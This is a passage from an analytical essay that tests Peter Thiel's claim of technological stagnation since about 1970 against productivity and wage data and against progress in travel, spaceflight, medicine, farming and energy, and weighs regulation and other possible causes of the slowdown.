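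Wages might also barely respond to computers because, by Hulten's rule, even very fast progress in a small sector adds little to productivity in the whole economy. Thiel reasons similarly in a 2019 conversation with the mathematician Eric Weinstein, saying that productivity growth of 5% a year in manufacturing means a lot more when manufacturing is 60% of the economy than when it is 20%. If those shares are used as Hulten's weights, manufacturing's contribution to annual productivity growth drops from 3 percentage points to 1. People now work mostly in services that are hard to automate, and Thiel's examples include nurses, waiters and yoga instructors.

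This explanation competes with the stagnation thesis, though Thiel offers it in support. He allows that manufacturers may be "still innovating as fast" as before. If so, the whole economy's growth can slow without technology slowing in any industry, because spending and jobs move to the industries that were always slow. Economists call this cost disease, after work by William Baumol in the 1960s. This explanation would weaken the case that regulators or a loss of nerve had held technology back.

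### From productivity to pay

Fast technology can also fail to raise the typical worker's pay if the gains go to other people. In *A Conversation with Peter Thiel*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2012) told Thiel he thought the benefits of recent technology had gone overwhelmingly to clever, well-educated people, and that this mattered more than any general slowdown. Thiel replied that even mean wages had risen only 20–25% since 1973, so inequality was "a secondary truth" and stagnation the primary one.

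The reply is reasonable, because inequality can explain why the median fell behind the mean but not why the mean itself grew slowly. However, mean wages leave out benefits and profits, so they too can fall behind what workers produce. Lawrence Mishel (2012) of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to American trade unions, compared pay with output over almost exactly Thiel's period. From 1973 to 2011, output per hour rose by about 80%, while the median worker's hourly pay and benefits rose by about 11%. Mishel attributed roughly a third of the gap to price indexes, since consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what American workers produced. He attributed the rest to greater inequality of pay and labour's smaller share of income.

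Growth of 80% over 38 years is about 1.6% a year, well below the 2.8% that Gordon gives for the middle of the century but far from zero. Median pay therefore correctly indicates a slowdown but greatly exaggerates it.

The first half of the 2020s shows how badly the inference can go wrong over a short period. Annual figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) show that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by about 8% in total over the five years from 2021 to 2025. Real hourly compensation, which includes benefits, fell by about 0.3% over the same period. Judged by pay alone, technology would seem to have stood still. The largest fall in real compensation came in 2022, when inflation cut it by 4.2%. The pandemic had also raised the starting point, because so many low-paid workers lost their jobs in 2020 that average pay jumped. Such distortions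 should matter less over four decades, but Mishel's figures suggest that pay and productivity can diverge for that long too.

Schmidt attributed America's earlier boom to a "demographic dividend", the boost a country gets when it has many workers for each child and pensioner. But because of the baby boom, Americans of working age had more dependants each in the 1960s than at any time between 1973 and 2012, so the dividend came mostly after wages stopped rising.

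Thiel had a better answer to Schmidt's other explanation, bad government. He argued that if technology were as powerful as Schmidt believed, it ought to outweigh a mediocre political system. That may be true, but it supports only the claim that technology has had a weak effect on incomes. The effect could be weak because the inventions are unimportant, because few people have adopted them, or because they affect a small part of the economy.

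Thiel's second piece of economic evidence in the same debate was Google's cash. He said the company was holding tens of billions of dollars at almost no interest, which made no sense if technology was accelerating and good investments were plentiful. Schmidt replied that Google was short of recruits, premises and regulatory permission rather than money, though one company's cash holdings can't settle much for either side.

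Wages might also respond late. Thiel dismisses this possibility, writing that 38 years "seems like an awfully long time", but electricity is a precedent for a delay of about forty years. Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but factories did not gain much in productivity until the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990. Manufacturers first had to replace the single steam engine and its shafts and belts with a motor on each machine, and then rearrange their buildings.

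### What productivity shows

Total factor productivity avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't depend on how employers, workers and shareholders divide the proceeds. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, a reply to the 2011 essay, made this point and then gave figures that largely supported Thiel. Productivity grew by 1.9% a year in the 1960s and 0.7% a year in the first decade of this century.

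Economists most often cite two estimates, Gordon's and one that John Fernald produced at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the…* (2016) gives Gordon's figures, and the FRBSF Economic Letter (2020) gives Fernald's.

| Average growth per year | Before the break | After the break | Computer boom | After the boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | 1.89% (1920–1970) | 0.57% (1970–1994) | 1.03% (1994–2004) | 0.4% (2004–2014) |
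| Fernald, business sector | 2% (1947–1973) | 0.6% (1974–1995) | 2% (1996–2004) | 0.4% (2004–2019) |

Both series have a sharp break around 1970. If Gordon's earlier rate had continued until 2014, the same labour and capital would have produced about 72% more than they did. This break is much better evidence for the stagnation thesis than flat wages.

Fernald and Gordon disagree about how fast productivity grew during the computer boom. Fernald estimates that it grew as fast from 1996 to 2004 as in the post-war golden age, while Gordon estimates that it grew only about half as fast as before 1970. They use different years and methods, and Fernald leaves out government and households. Output per hour, a simpler measure, also grew quickly during the boom, rising 3.3% a year from 1998 to 2005, compared with 2.1% a year from 1947 to 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

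The boom is hard to reconcile with the view that America lost its nerve around 1970 and never recovered. It fits better with the idea that computers took a few decades to raise productivity, though the benefit did not last. In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, Fernald (2014) found that productivity growth slowed before the recession, so the banking crisis could not have started the slowdown. It was concentrated in industries that produce information technology or use it intensively, and he described it as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains. If he is right, the weakness after 2004 came largely from the part of the economy that Thiel exempts from stagnation.

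The most recent productivity figures are better. According to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.2% a year, which is up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and matches the average since 1947. Real hourly compensation rose by only 1.0% over the year, and labour's share of output was 53.0%, near the lowest on record.

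*The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014) predicted that output per hour in the whole economy would grow by 1.3% a year in the 25 to 40 years after 2007. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by about 1.75% a year since then. The whole-economy measure, which includes government, usually grows more slowly, but Gordon's forecast still looks somewhat too low so far.

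It is too early to conclude that the stagnation is over. The average since 1947 includes the slow decades, so growth can match it and still be slower than in the 1950s. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker, even if the equipment is no better than before. Total factor productivity removes that effect. In *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, Dror Poleg charts Fernald's version of this measure, which also corrects for how hard firms work their staff and machines. Using data to June 2026, he finds no sustained acceleration in the AI era.

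Cowen had already begun to think that the great stagnation might be ending. *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, a 2024 report on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes his provisional change of mind to advances in AI, solar power, space and biotechnology, and adds that official statistics were "as dull as ever". The official figures for output per hour have improved since, but he based his view on the technologies themselves, whereas Thiel infers the state of technology from the statistics. If these inventions take as long as electricity did to raise total factor productivity, Cowen could be right about them decades before the statistics show it.

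### Benefits that the statistics miss

The economy may have done better than the statistics show, because output as economists measure it mostly counts what people pay for, and people pay nothing for web searches, maps, video calls and encyclopaedias. Thiel is scornful of attempts to count such gains. Statisticians make hedonic adjustments, which count it as a price cut when a product improves but its price stays the same. He has asked whether a flatter iPhone is such a large adjustment that "Grandma should be happy to eat cat food". He objects that a better phone doesn't help someone who cannot afford groceries.

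Chad Syverson (2017) of the University of Chicago tested whether unmeasured digital benefits could explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. He estimated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. Published estimates of what people gain from the internet and related technologies were far smaller. He also found the slowdown in dozens of countries, and its size was unrelated to how much their people and industries used digital technology. If unmeasured benefits were the cause, the countries that used digital technology most should have had the largest apparent slowdowns.

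His third test concerned the industries that make and service digital products. They could account for even a modest part of the missing output only if their true growth were several times the recorded figure. He then considered whether companies were paying staff to make things they gave away. If so, measured national income would exceed measured output, because the wages would count and the free products would not. Income did exceed output after 2004, but the gap began before the slowdown and reflected unusually high profits, not wages.

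David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) came to a similar conclusion by a different method. They corrected the official prices of computers and other hardware, which had fallen faster than the statistics recorded. This raised measured growth more in the boom years of 1995 to 2004 than afterwards, because America made more of its own hardware during the boom. The correction therefore made the measured slowdown slightly larger. They accepted that free digital services make people's leisure more enjoyable, but considered most of that benefit separate from the output of businesses.

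These studies make mismeasurement an unlikely explanation for the slowdown since 2004, but they provide much less evidence about the one that began around 1970. *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* mentions a claim that most of the trends that seem to bend in 1971 are measurement errors, because persistent inflation began then and can distort long data series. The author finds this plausible but is suspicious, because energy use per person bends at about the same time and "kilowatts don't inflate". Measuring energy use avoids errors in prices, but people may also use less energy because their machines have become more efficient.

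### How long people have to work

Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, in *Peter Thiel's Pessimism Is (Largely) Mistaken*, measure progress by time prices. A time price is the working time needed to earn the price of a good:

time price = money price ÷ hourly income

Someone who earns $20 an hour must work an hour and a half to buy a $30 shirt, so that is the shirt's time price. Tupy and Pooley find that the average time price of 50 basic commodities fell by 71.6% between 1980 and 2018. The work that bought one unit in 1980 therefore bought 3.52 units in 2018 (1 ÷ 0.284). American blue-collar workers could buy 3.61 times as much for an hour's work in 2019 as in 1979, based on 35 everyday items such as appliances and clothing.

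The time price of a good can fall while real wages stay flat, because it measures wages against the price of that good alone. If an hour's pay buys three times as many clothes and washing machines as it once did, but hardly more overall, other things must have become harder to afford, probably housing, medical care and education. Many of the cheaper goods also come from Asian factories, and Thiel would class much of that gain as globalisation rather than new technology.

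Thiel has said that economic growth of 4% a year would solve America's problems. Tupy and Pooley reply that "global resource abundance" has grown by an average of 4.38% a year across 18 sets of data. They calculate this abundance by multiplying what an hour's work buys by the world's population. For the 50 commodities, an hour's work bought 3.52 times as much at the end of the period as at the start, and the population was 1.712 times as large, so they get growth of 4.84% a year. Without the population growth, the rate is about 3.4%. None of these rates is comparable to growth in American GDP, because they cover selected goods and the whole world.

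Readers of Tupy and Pooley's article objected that its American gains looked small beside those of poorer countries. A Chinese worker who needed eight hours to earn a day's food in 1960 needed about 18 minutes in 2021, a saving of 7.7 hours. One reader put the American saving at less than an hour and concluded that China had made almost ten times as much progress. But hours saved are a misleading measure, because an American who needed only an hour in 1960 could not have saved more than that. The same reader also asked how fast American time prices fell in the fifty years before, which is a better question because the stagnation thesis compares two periods and Tupy and Pooley give figures for only one. Some of their data go back to 1850, so they may be able to make the comparison, but the article does not break the growth rates down by period.

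### Growth by constant amounts

All these comparisons assume that healthy growth means a steady percentage increase each year. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, disputes this in *Additive Growth* (2022). In most growth models, new ideas multiply the productivity of old ones, so productivity grows exponentially. Philippon found that total factor productivity in the United States and other rich countries has followed a straight line more closely than an exponential curve, rising by about the same amount each year.

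Suppose productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year. It grows by 2% in the first year, but after fifty years it stands at 200, and the same 2 points are only 1%. An economist who looked at percentages would report that growth had halved, although inventors and engineers were adding as much each year as before. On this view, only a fall in the yearly amount counts as a slowdown. Philippon finds occasional changes in that amount, including an increase in the United States around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity.

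His approach makes the break around 1970 look smaller, but it doesn't remove it from Gordon's figures. If productivity is 100 in 1920, Gordon's growth rates take it to about 255 in 1970 and 337 in 2014. The average gain fell from 3.1 points a year before 1970 to 1.9 after, a drop of 40%, while the percentage growth rate fell by about two thirds. The decade from 1994 to 2004 looks much better in points than in percentages. Productivity gained 3.2 points a year, slightly more than the average from 1920 to 1970. It gained only 1.6 points a year from 1970 to 1994 and 1.3 from 2004 to 2014.

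Median pay barely grew in percentage or absolute terms, so Philippon's finding weakens the argument from productivity more than the argument from median pay. His finding is also compatible with Thiel's claim that the average researcher now achieves less.

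## Travel, space, medicine and farming: the slowdown field by field

Productivity figures cover whole economies, so they can't show which technologies slowed down. Thiel and the Founders Fund manifesto name particular fields and give enough numbers for a reader to compare their claims with what has happened since 2011.

### Travel

Travel speed is the simplest example of the slowdown. In the 2011 essay, Thiel writes that travel got faster for centuries, from sailing ships to railways, cars and aeroplanes, and that the trend reversed when Concorde left service in 2003. In the passage that Ngo and Nixon reproduce, he recalls that *Popular Science* asked on a 1964 cover who would fly its readers at 2,000 miles an hour.

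Nothing has replaced Concorde since it retired in 2003, so Thiel's claim still holds. But airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and for most passengers speed levelled off about a decade before the stagnation supposedly began. Boeing's 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about the speed of today's airliners. Flying did keep getting safer, and a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell roughly fortyfold between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022. That is refinement, though some passengers might value it more than saving three hours on an Atlantic crossing.

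Noise did a lot to stop supersonic travel. In 1964, military aircraft made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months so that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could learn what the public would tolerate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA barred civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over the United States. Because the rule limited speed rather than noise, even an airliner that made no boom couldn't have flown at supersonic speed from New York to Los Angeles.

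A supersonic aircraft makes a boom because it outruns its own pressure waves, which merge into a shock wave. NASA's experimental X-59 has a long, thin nose and a body shaped to keep the waves from merging, so people below should hear a thump instead of a bang. By early June 2026 it had made 15 flights and reached Mach 0.95, just under the speed of sound, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). The start-up Boom Supersonic's XB-1 test jet, which broke the sound barrier in 2025, instead relies on flying high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground.

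*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (FAA, 2026) announces a proposed noise standard for supersonic aircraft and promises a second rule later in the year. The FAA would also repeal the 1973 ban, and BNN Bloomberg reports that the agency aims to finish by mid-2027.

Lifting the ban on supersonic flight over land would be a fair test of how much it mattered. Concorde was free to fly at supersonic speeds over the oceans and still found few buyers. Wings are less efficient above the speed of sound. At cruising speed, Concorde got about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, while a large subsonic airliner gets about 17, so Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger. Boom's planned airliner would fly at Mach 1.7, so even if it succeeds, it won't match Concorde's Mach 2. Quiet supersonic flight over land would be a new ability,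 but no paying passenger has flown that way yet.

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Thiel said in 2016 that self-driving cars would be "almost as big as the car itself", but in 2019 he said they were "not that big an innovation". They are hard to classify under his distinction between "atoms" (the physical world) and "bits" (computing), because they are physical machines driven by software.

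### Space

In the manifesto, Bruce Gibney wrote that getting a kilogram into orbit cost about $19,000 and that this had hardly changed since the 1960s. He added that the United States would be unable to launch its own astronauts once the Shuttle program ended.

The price has since fallen by roughly 85% after inflation. SpaceX advertises a launch of its Falcon 9 rocket for about $70 million. The rocket can lift about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit and still return its first stage, so a full load costs about $4,000 a kilogram. Founders Fund, as an investor in SpaceX, had an interest in forecasting a tenfold fall, but its forecast was not far off.

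Much of the saving comes from landing the first stage and flying it again, which SpaceX first did in 2017. The engines burn kerosene and liquid oxygen, as many rockets of the 1950s did, so the Falcon 9 is a refinement if judged by its working principle. But its effects have been large. About a thousand working satellites circled the Earth in 2011, and more than 10,000 do now, most of them part of SpaceX's own internet service. The manifesto seems to have been right that almost nobody new would go to space while prices stayed very high, and that a big enough cut would change this.

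Crewed flight has a worse record. Thiel told Fukuyama that the Shuttle cost more than Apollo, did less and was probably less safe. Over the whole programme, a Shuttle flight cost an average of about $1.5 billion and could lift 27.5 tonnes, which works out to about $55,000 a kilogram at full capacity. Two of the five orbiters that reached space broke up with their crews aboard.

In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the moon, the first people to go there since 1972. They didn't land, or even enter lunar orbit as the crew of Apollo 8 had in 1968. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech to the first landing, while the Artemis rocket, whose main engines date from the Shuttle, took more than fifteen from an act of Congress to its first crewed flight. Lower funding explains only some of the difference. NASA received over 4% of federal spending at its peak in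 1966 and receives less than 0.5% now. But NASA's inspector general also put the cost of each early Artemis launch at about $4.1 billion, nearly sixty times the price of a Falcon 9.

### Medicine

Thiel's figures show a modest slowdown in life-expectancy gains for American men, from 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990 to 3.8 years between 1990 and 2010. The second gain is based on a 2010 life expectancy of 75.6 years, which turned out to be too low. The government's final figure was 76.2, which raises the gain to 4.4 years and nearly removes the slowdown.

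American men's life expectancy rose by only 1.5 years between 1950 and 1970, partly because so many of them smoked and died of heart disease. By this measure, which Thiel himself uses, medicine sped up at about the time he says it slowed down. His argument is stronger in The Harvard Salient, where he compares recent gains with those from earlier in the twentieth century, because men gained 7.5 years between 1930 and 1950.

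American life expectancy did stall after Thiel wrote the essay. For men, it fell to 73.5 years in 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 76.5 by 2024. But Swedish men, whose doctors have much the same drugs and scanners, live to about 82. Overdoses, guns, road deaths and obesity account for much of the American shortfall, so the stall is weak evidence that medical technology has stagnated.

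In 2011, Thiel also saw "far fewer blockbuster drugs in the pipeline" and expected drug companies to lose about a third of their revenue within three years as patents expired. He was writing at a low point for drug approvals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved about 23 new drugs a year from 2001 to 2010 and nearly 50 a year from 2021 to 2025.

In reply, Thiel told The Harvard Salient he suspects the FDA can't approve too many blockbusters because paying for them would bankrupt the country, so it approves "orphan" drugs for rare diseases instead. Orphan drugs do make up about half of recent approvals. But the law requires the FDA to judge drugs on safety and effectiveness, not price, and the agency has approved two obesity drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, that are now the best-selling medicines in the world.

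In the main trial of tirzepatide, people on the highest dose lost about 21% of their weight in 72 weeks, compared with 3% on a placebo. Tirzepatide and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite but lasts only a couple of minutes in the blood. Scientists identified the hormone in the 1980s. The first such drug reached the market in 2005 as a diabetes treatment that patients injected twice a day, and chemists then altered the molecule until one injection lasted a week. Each step was a refinement, but together they made very large weight loss common without surgery, which no earlier medicine had done.

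Gene editing is more clearly a fundamental advance. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that a bacterial defence system called CRISPR could cut DNA at almost any chosen place, guided by a short strand of RNA. Older editing tools needed a new protein for each target. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in late 2023. In its main trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain crises for at least a year. The treatment is a cure, or close to one, that didn't exist when Thiel wrote his essay. But it costs over $2 million and requires chemotherapy, so too few people have had it to affect national statistics.

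In its manifesto, Founders Fund called DNA sequencing "extremely slow, expensive, and inaccurate", a complaint that was out of date almost at once. The cost of reading a human genome had just fallen from about $9 million in early 2007 to about $21,000 in early 2011. Makers of sequencing machines now advertise prices of $100 to $200 per genome, excluding staff and equipment. Many machines still read fluorescent labels, the method Founders Fund blamed, while others use a newer principle and measure changes in an electric current as DNA passes through a tiny pore.

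According to the manifesto, cheaper sequencing would remove a major obstacle to new treatments. Sequencing has since become about a hundred times cheaper, but drug approvals have only doubled, so its cost can't have been the main obstacle. Progress against cancer has also been steady but undramatic. Thiel wrote that victory seemed farther away than in 1970. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, has fallen by about a third since 1991, but much of that is because people gave up smoking.

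### Farming, by percentages and by amounts

In agriculture, Thiel's figures are good enough for a worked example. He says that the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yielding crops, fertiliser and irrigation after the Second World War) raised grain yields by 126% from 1950 to 1980, and that they had risen by only 47% since. If the second period also lasted thirty years, the growth rates are:

2.26^(1/30) − 1 ≈ 2.8% a year

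1.47^(1/30) − 1 ≈ 1.3% a year

Now set the yield in 1950 at 100. It reaches 226 in 1980 and 332 in 2010 (226 × 1.47).

| Period | Total growth | Growth per year | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1980 | 126% | 2.8% | 126 | 4.2 |
| 1980–2010 | 47% | 1.3% | 106 | 3.5 |

Progress slowed by more than half in percentage terms, but by about a sixth in absolute terms. To grow by 126% again, yields would have had to gain 285 points after 1980, more than twice as much extra grain per hectare as during the Green Revolution. The choice between these measures matters here, as in Philippon's work on productivity, because a constant yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

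Whether farming has slowed depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or in kilograms. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization puts world cereal yields at about 1.35 tonnes per hectare in 1961, 2.16 in 1980, 3.56 in 2010 and 4.2 in 2022. The growth rate fell from about 2.5% a year between 1961 and 1980 to 1.7% between 1980 and 2010 and 1.4% after that, but the average yearly gain rose from about 43 kilograms per hectare to 47 and then to a little over 50.

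The better measure depends on the question. Amounts are probably better for judging whether plant breeders and farmers are achieving less than they used to, since an extra kilogram of wheat fed as many people in 2010 as in 1960. For judging the risk of famine, it is better to compare yields with population. Thiel makes this comparison too, and says that yields had barely kept pace since 1980. World population grew by about 78% in the first period and 57% in the second. By his figures, yield per head of population rose by about a quarter and then fell by 6%, while by the Food and Agriculture Organization's it rose by about 5% after 1980. Either figure for the second period fits his description. But yields can barely keep pace with population even without a technological slowdown, so the comparison doesn't support the stagnation thesis much.

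World yields are also a flawed test of Thiel's claim about rich countries. Much of the Green Revolution consisted of farmers in Mexico, India and elsewhere in Asia adopting fertiliser, which German chemists had learned to make cheaply before the First World War, and short-stalked wheat and rice that could carry heavier heads of grain. The new varieties were inventions, but much of the gain came from copying, which Thiel would normally call globalisation. American maize is a fairer test, because farmers there had already adopted most of these advances by the 1950s. Its yield has since risen by about two bushels an acre each year, with no obvious break around 1970.

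Genetically modified crops, which American farmers began planting widely in 1996, are a new kind of technology because they can carry genes from unrelated species. Gene-edited foods have been on sale since 2019. Neither of these fundamental advances has made yields rise much faster.

### The choice of fields and of the 1960s

The evidence in these fields is mixed, and Thiel chose the fields himself. He tends to pick advances that people in the 1960s looked forward to, such as supersonic travel, moon bases and a cure for cancer. That selection highlights disappointments and leaves out inventions that hardly anyone was waiting for, such as MRI, first used to scan a human body in 1977, and in vitro fertilisation, which has led to more than ten million births since the first in 1978.

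He also leaves out evidence that would help his case. He complains that most of San Francisco's houses look like they were built in the 1950s and 1960s, but he gives no figures for construction. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2023) estimated that output per worker in American construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Even if part of that decline is measurement error, construction has a worse record than any field he discusses in detail.

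Virginia Postrel has a different objection to what Thiel counts as progress. In *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future*, she argues that he and the novelist Neal Stephenson dismiss "the everyday pleasures of ordinary people". Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* quotes a remark that supports her point, in which Thiel complains that people use a phone as powerful as all the computers of the Apollo era to "throw angry birds at pigs".

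Postrel thinks mid-century Americans believed in progress because they had lived through it. They remembered epidemics before vaccines and ironing before wash-and-wear fabrics. They were less keen on grand projects, and July 1969, the month of the moon landing, was the only time a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost. She would rather people noticed modest gains, such as the steep fall in the need for blood transfusions. This is a good argument about why people lost faith in progress, but it doesn't show that modest gains have come as fast since 1970 as before. She agrees with Thiel that political barriers have made it harder to innovate in physical technology than in computing.

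Her best evidence against the 1960s as a baseline comes from the management writer Peter Drucker. In 1967 he wrote that economic development was taken for granted before 1913, but "since then we've apparently gone sterile". He thought that, except for plastics, the industries behind the previous fifty years of growth rested on technologies already well known in 1913, and that only the computer might change this.

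Thiel told The Harvard Salient that in 1967 society was "advancing on many different fronts", but Drucker drew the opposite conclusion about the same year. Drucker's view is close to Smil's dating of the great inventions. But productivity had grown quickly for decades by the time Drucker wrote, so a shortage of new industries can be real while the economy does very well out of the old ones. Important inventions are also hard to recognize in their first years, and Thiel's essay appeared less than a year before the CRISPR paper.

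Measuring progress from the late 1960s makes some fields look better than others. Spaceflight was then at a peak funded by the Cold War, so almost any later period looks like a decline. Men's life expectancy had hardly changed in the previous decade, so medicine's progress since then looks good by comparison.

### What might have slowed things down

Thiel at first declined to explain the slowdown, telling McCullagh (2011) in *Talking tech with Peter Thiel, investor and philanthropist (Q&A)* that the question of why was "the one that I've tried to avoid". He worried that the right would blame environmentalism, the left would blame Reagan, and nobody would ask whether a slowdown had happened. Within a few months he too blamed environmentalism, telling Fukuyama that it had made people deeply suspicious of anything that manipulates nature.

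The case that regulation caused the slowdown is strongest in travel, where a US rule banned civilian supersonic flight over land for half a century. There is some evidence in farming too. The Philippines approved golden rice, which carries added genes to prevent vitamin A deficiency, in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Construction also fits. Thiel pointed out to Fukuyama that workers finished the Golden Gate Bridge in about three and a half years in the 1930s, while a new access road to it would take at least six. Regulation explains spaceflight less well, since launch prices fell by 85% without major deregulation.

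The dates in medicine don't fit this explanation well. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Until 1962, Congress did not require drug makers to prove that their products worked. Tougher rules may well have kept the decline going, but neither they nor a change of culture in the late 1960s can have started it. Scannell and colleagues did include regulators' growing caution among their explanations, along with the need for new drugs to compete with all the good ones that already exist.

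Thiel would speed up drug development by ending the requirement for double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. Approvals would surely rise, but fewer people would know which drugs worked, so the extra approvals would be poor evidence of progress.

He often links regulation to a fear of risk. In Comment's *Hope in the Valley*, he says that regulators couldn't approve the polio vaccine today, because early mistakes killed fifteen or twenty people and a similar accident now would delay it by another twenty years. In the 1955 accident, one manufacturer's batches contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. In April 2021, though, after six cases of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot, American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine for only ten days. That was during an emergency, and Thiel could fairly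 reply that regulators can move this fast when they fear delay more than they fear the vaccine.

Thiel tends to pass over the benefits of caution. In *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling retells an argument by the political scientist Jon Askonas that a ban on leaded petrol in the 1920s would have set aviation back by decades, because early aircraft engines needed the additive. That may be true, but leaded petrol also poisoned children for about fifty years, so a ban would have made children healthier even if it made aeroplanes worse.

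The third cause Thiel suspects is the way governments fund research. He told The Harvard Salient that in the 1950s and 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, amounted to one person who knew twenty great people and gave them money, and that formal applications and peer review replaced this in the 1970s. He also says that only about 2% of grants from the National Institutes of Health go to scientists under 40. In medicine, Katalin Karikó's career strongly supports his case. She struggled for years to win grants for her work on messenger RNA, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995, but she shared a Nobel Prize in 2023 for research that made the mRNA Covid vaccines possible. The system doesn't stop every strange idea, though, since CRISPR came out of ordinary academic research on bacteria.

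Thiel complains that government does too much, but he also sees a role for it. He told MIT Technology Review that nuclear power could probably not restart in America without the state, which he said no longer believes in complex planning. Spaceflight partly supports his view. NASA helped pay to develop the Falcon 9, but it set a goal and a fixed payment and left the design to SpaceX. For the Artemis rocket, Congress specified much of the design and NASA paid the contractors' costs.

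Cowen thinks progress slowed because the easy discoveries are gone. In Comment, Thiel summarises this view as "the cupboard is bare", and dislikes it because it seems to recommend austerity. A newspaper column excerpted in HotAir's *Where are the other Steve Jobses?* gives a more hopeful version. It compares researchers to climbers who think they can see the top of a hill, then discover a steeper one behind it, so breakthroughs in cancer or genetics will come, but later than anyone hoped. Medicine fits this version best. Scientists had read nearly all of the human genome by 2003, but the first CRISPR treatment took another twenty years, and most common diseases turned out to involve hundreds of genes.

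Cowen's explanation, that the easy discoveries have already been made, is hard to separate from the argument about regulation, because both imply that each new drug will cost more than the last. The steady decline since 1950 in new drugs per dollar of research somewhat favours Cowen. The partial recovery after 2010 counts against the idea that discoveries have permanently run out.

Smil goes further than Cowen. According to Kiesling, he sees slower progress as a return to normal that reflects the physical difficulty of the work. Kiesling agrees with Thiel that the main limits are social and political, but she wouldn't say that technology has stagnated. She also thinks Smil is wrong to assume that a period as creative as the nineteenth century can't happen again, since no one can know that without trying.

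Physics does not explain well why rockets are expensive, since reaching orbit took the same energy in 1970 as it does now. Crop yields also seem to have room to rise. The best American maize growers have harvested more than 600 bushels an acre in competitions, over three times the national average, though few farms could afford their methods. Smil's view fits flight best. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and most airlines have flown just below that speed since 1958, even over oceans, where no law stopped them from going faster.

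## Why Thiel counts wind and solar power as refinements

Thiel thinks progress has failed more badly in energy than in almost any other field, and his usual examples are wind and solar power. He and Bruce Gibney object that the electricity costs too much, that the designs are old and have little room to improve, that the companies behind them were bad businesses, and that turbines and panels take up too much space. Only the complaint about old designs is about refinement, since an old technology can be cheap and a good invention can still ruin its first investors.

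### Cost

In the 2011 essay, quoted in *Whither Hence?*, Thiel wrote that "clean tech" had become a euphemism for "energy too expensive to afford". He expected that, without dramatic breakthroughs, the alternative to expensive oil would be cheap, dirty coal rather than "much-more-expensive wind, algae, or solar". At a San Francisco conference that year, he called clean technology a "disaster", according to Greentech Media's *Peter Thiel Doesn't Like Cleantech VC, Mankind*.

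He was right about solar power at the time, but not about wind. In 2011 the US Energy Information Administration estimated that electricity from new plants opening in 2016 would cost about $95 a megawatt-hour for coal, $97 for onshore wind, $114 for nuclear power and $211 for solar panels. On these estimates, wind cost about the same as coal and less than the nuclear power Thiel prefers, although they leave out the cost of backup for windless days. Solar power has since become far cheaper without the kind of breakthrough he thought it needed.

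Thiel found support in Warren Buffett's purchase of the railway company BNSF, agreed in late 2009. Coal made up 40% of American rail freight, so Thiel told McCullagh the purchase was "an all-out bet that clean tech is going to fail". But Buffett's company also owned MidAmerican Energy, an Iowa utility that had been building wind farms since 2004, so Buffett was betting on both coal and wind. American coal production has roughly halved since 2011, though world coal use has reached new records.

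### The age of the design

In the manifesto, Founders Fund complains that energy companies prefer "incremental improvements on long-established alternative technologies (wind, solar)". Gibney thinks the physical limits of wind and solar will keep them from ever matching conventional energy on a large scale at a lower price. He would rather somebody invented "an alternative to alternatives".

Wind and solar power are old. The Scottish engineer James Blyth was lighting his holiday cottage with a wind turbine by 1887, and Charles Brush built a much bigger one in Cleveland that winter. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in April 1954. It converted about 6% of the sunlight it received into electricity.

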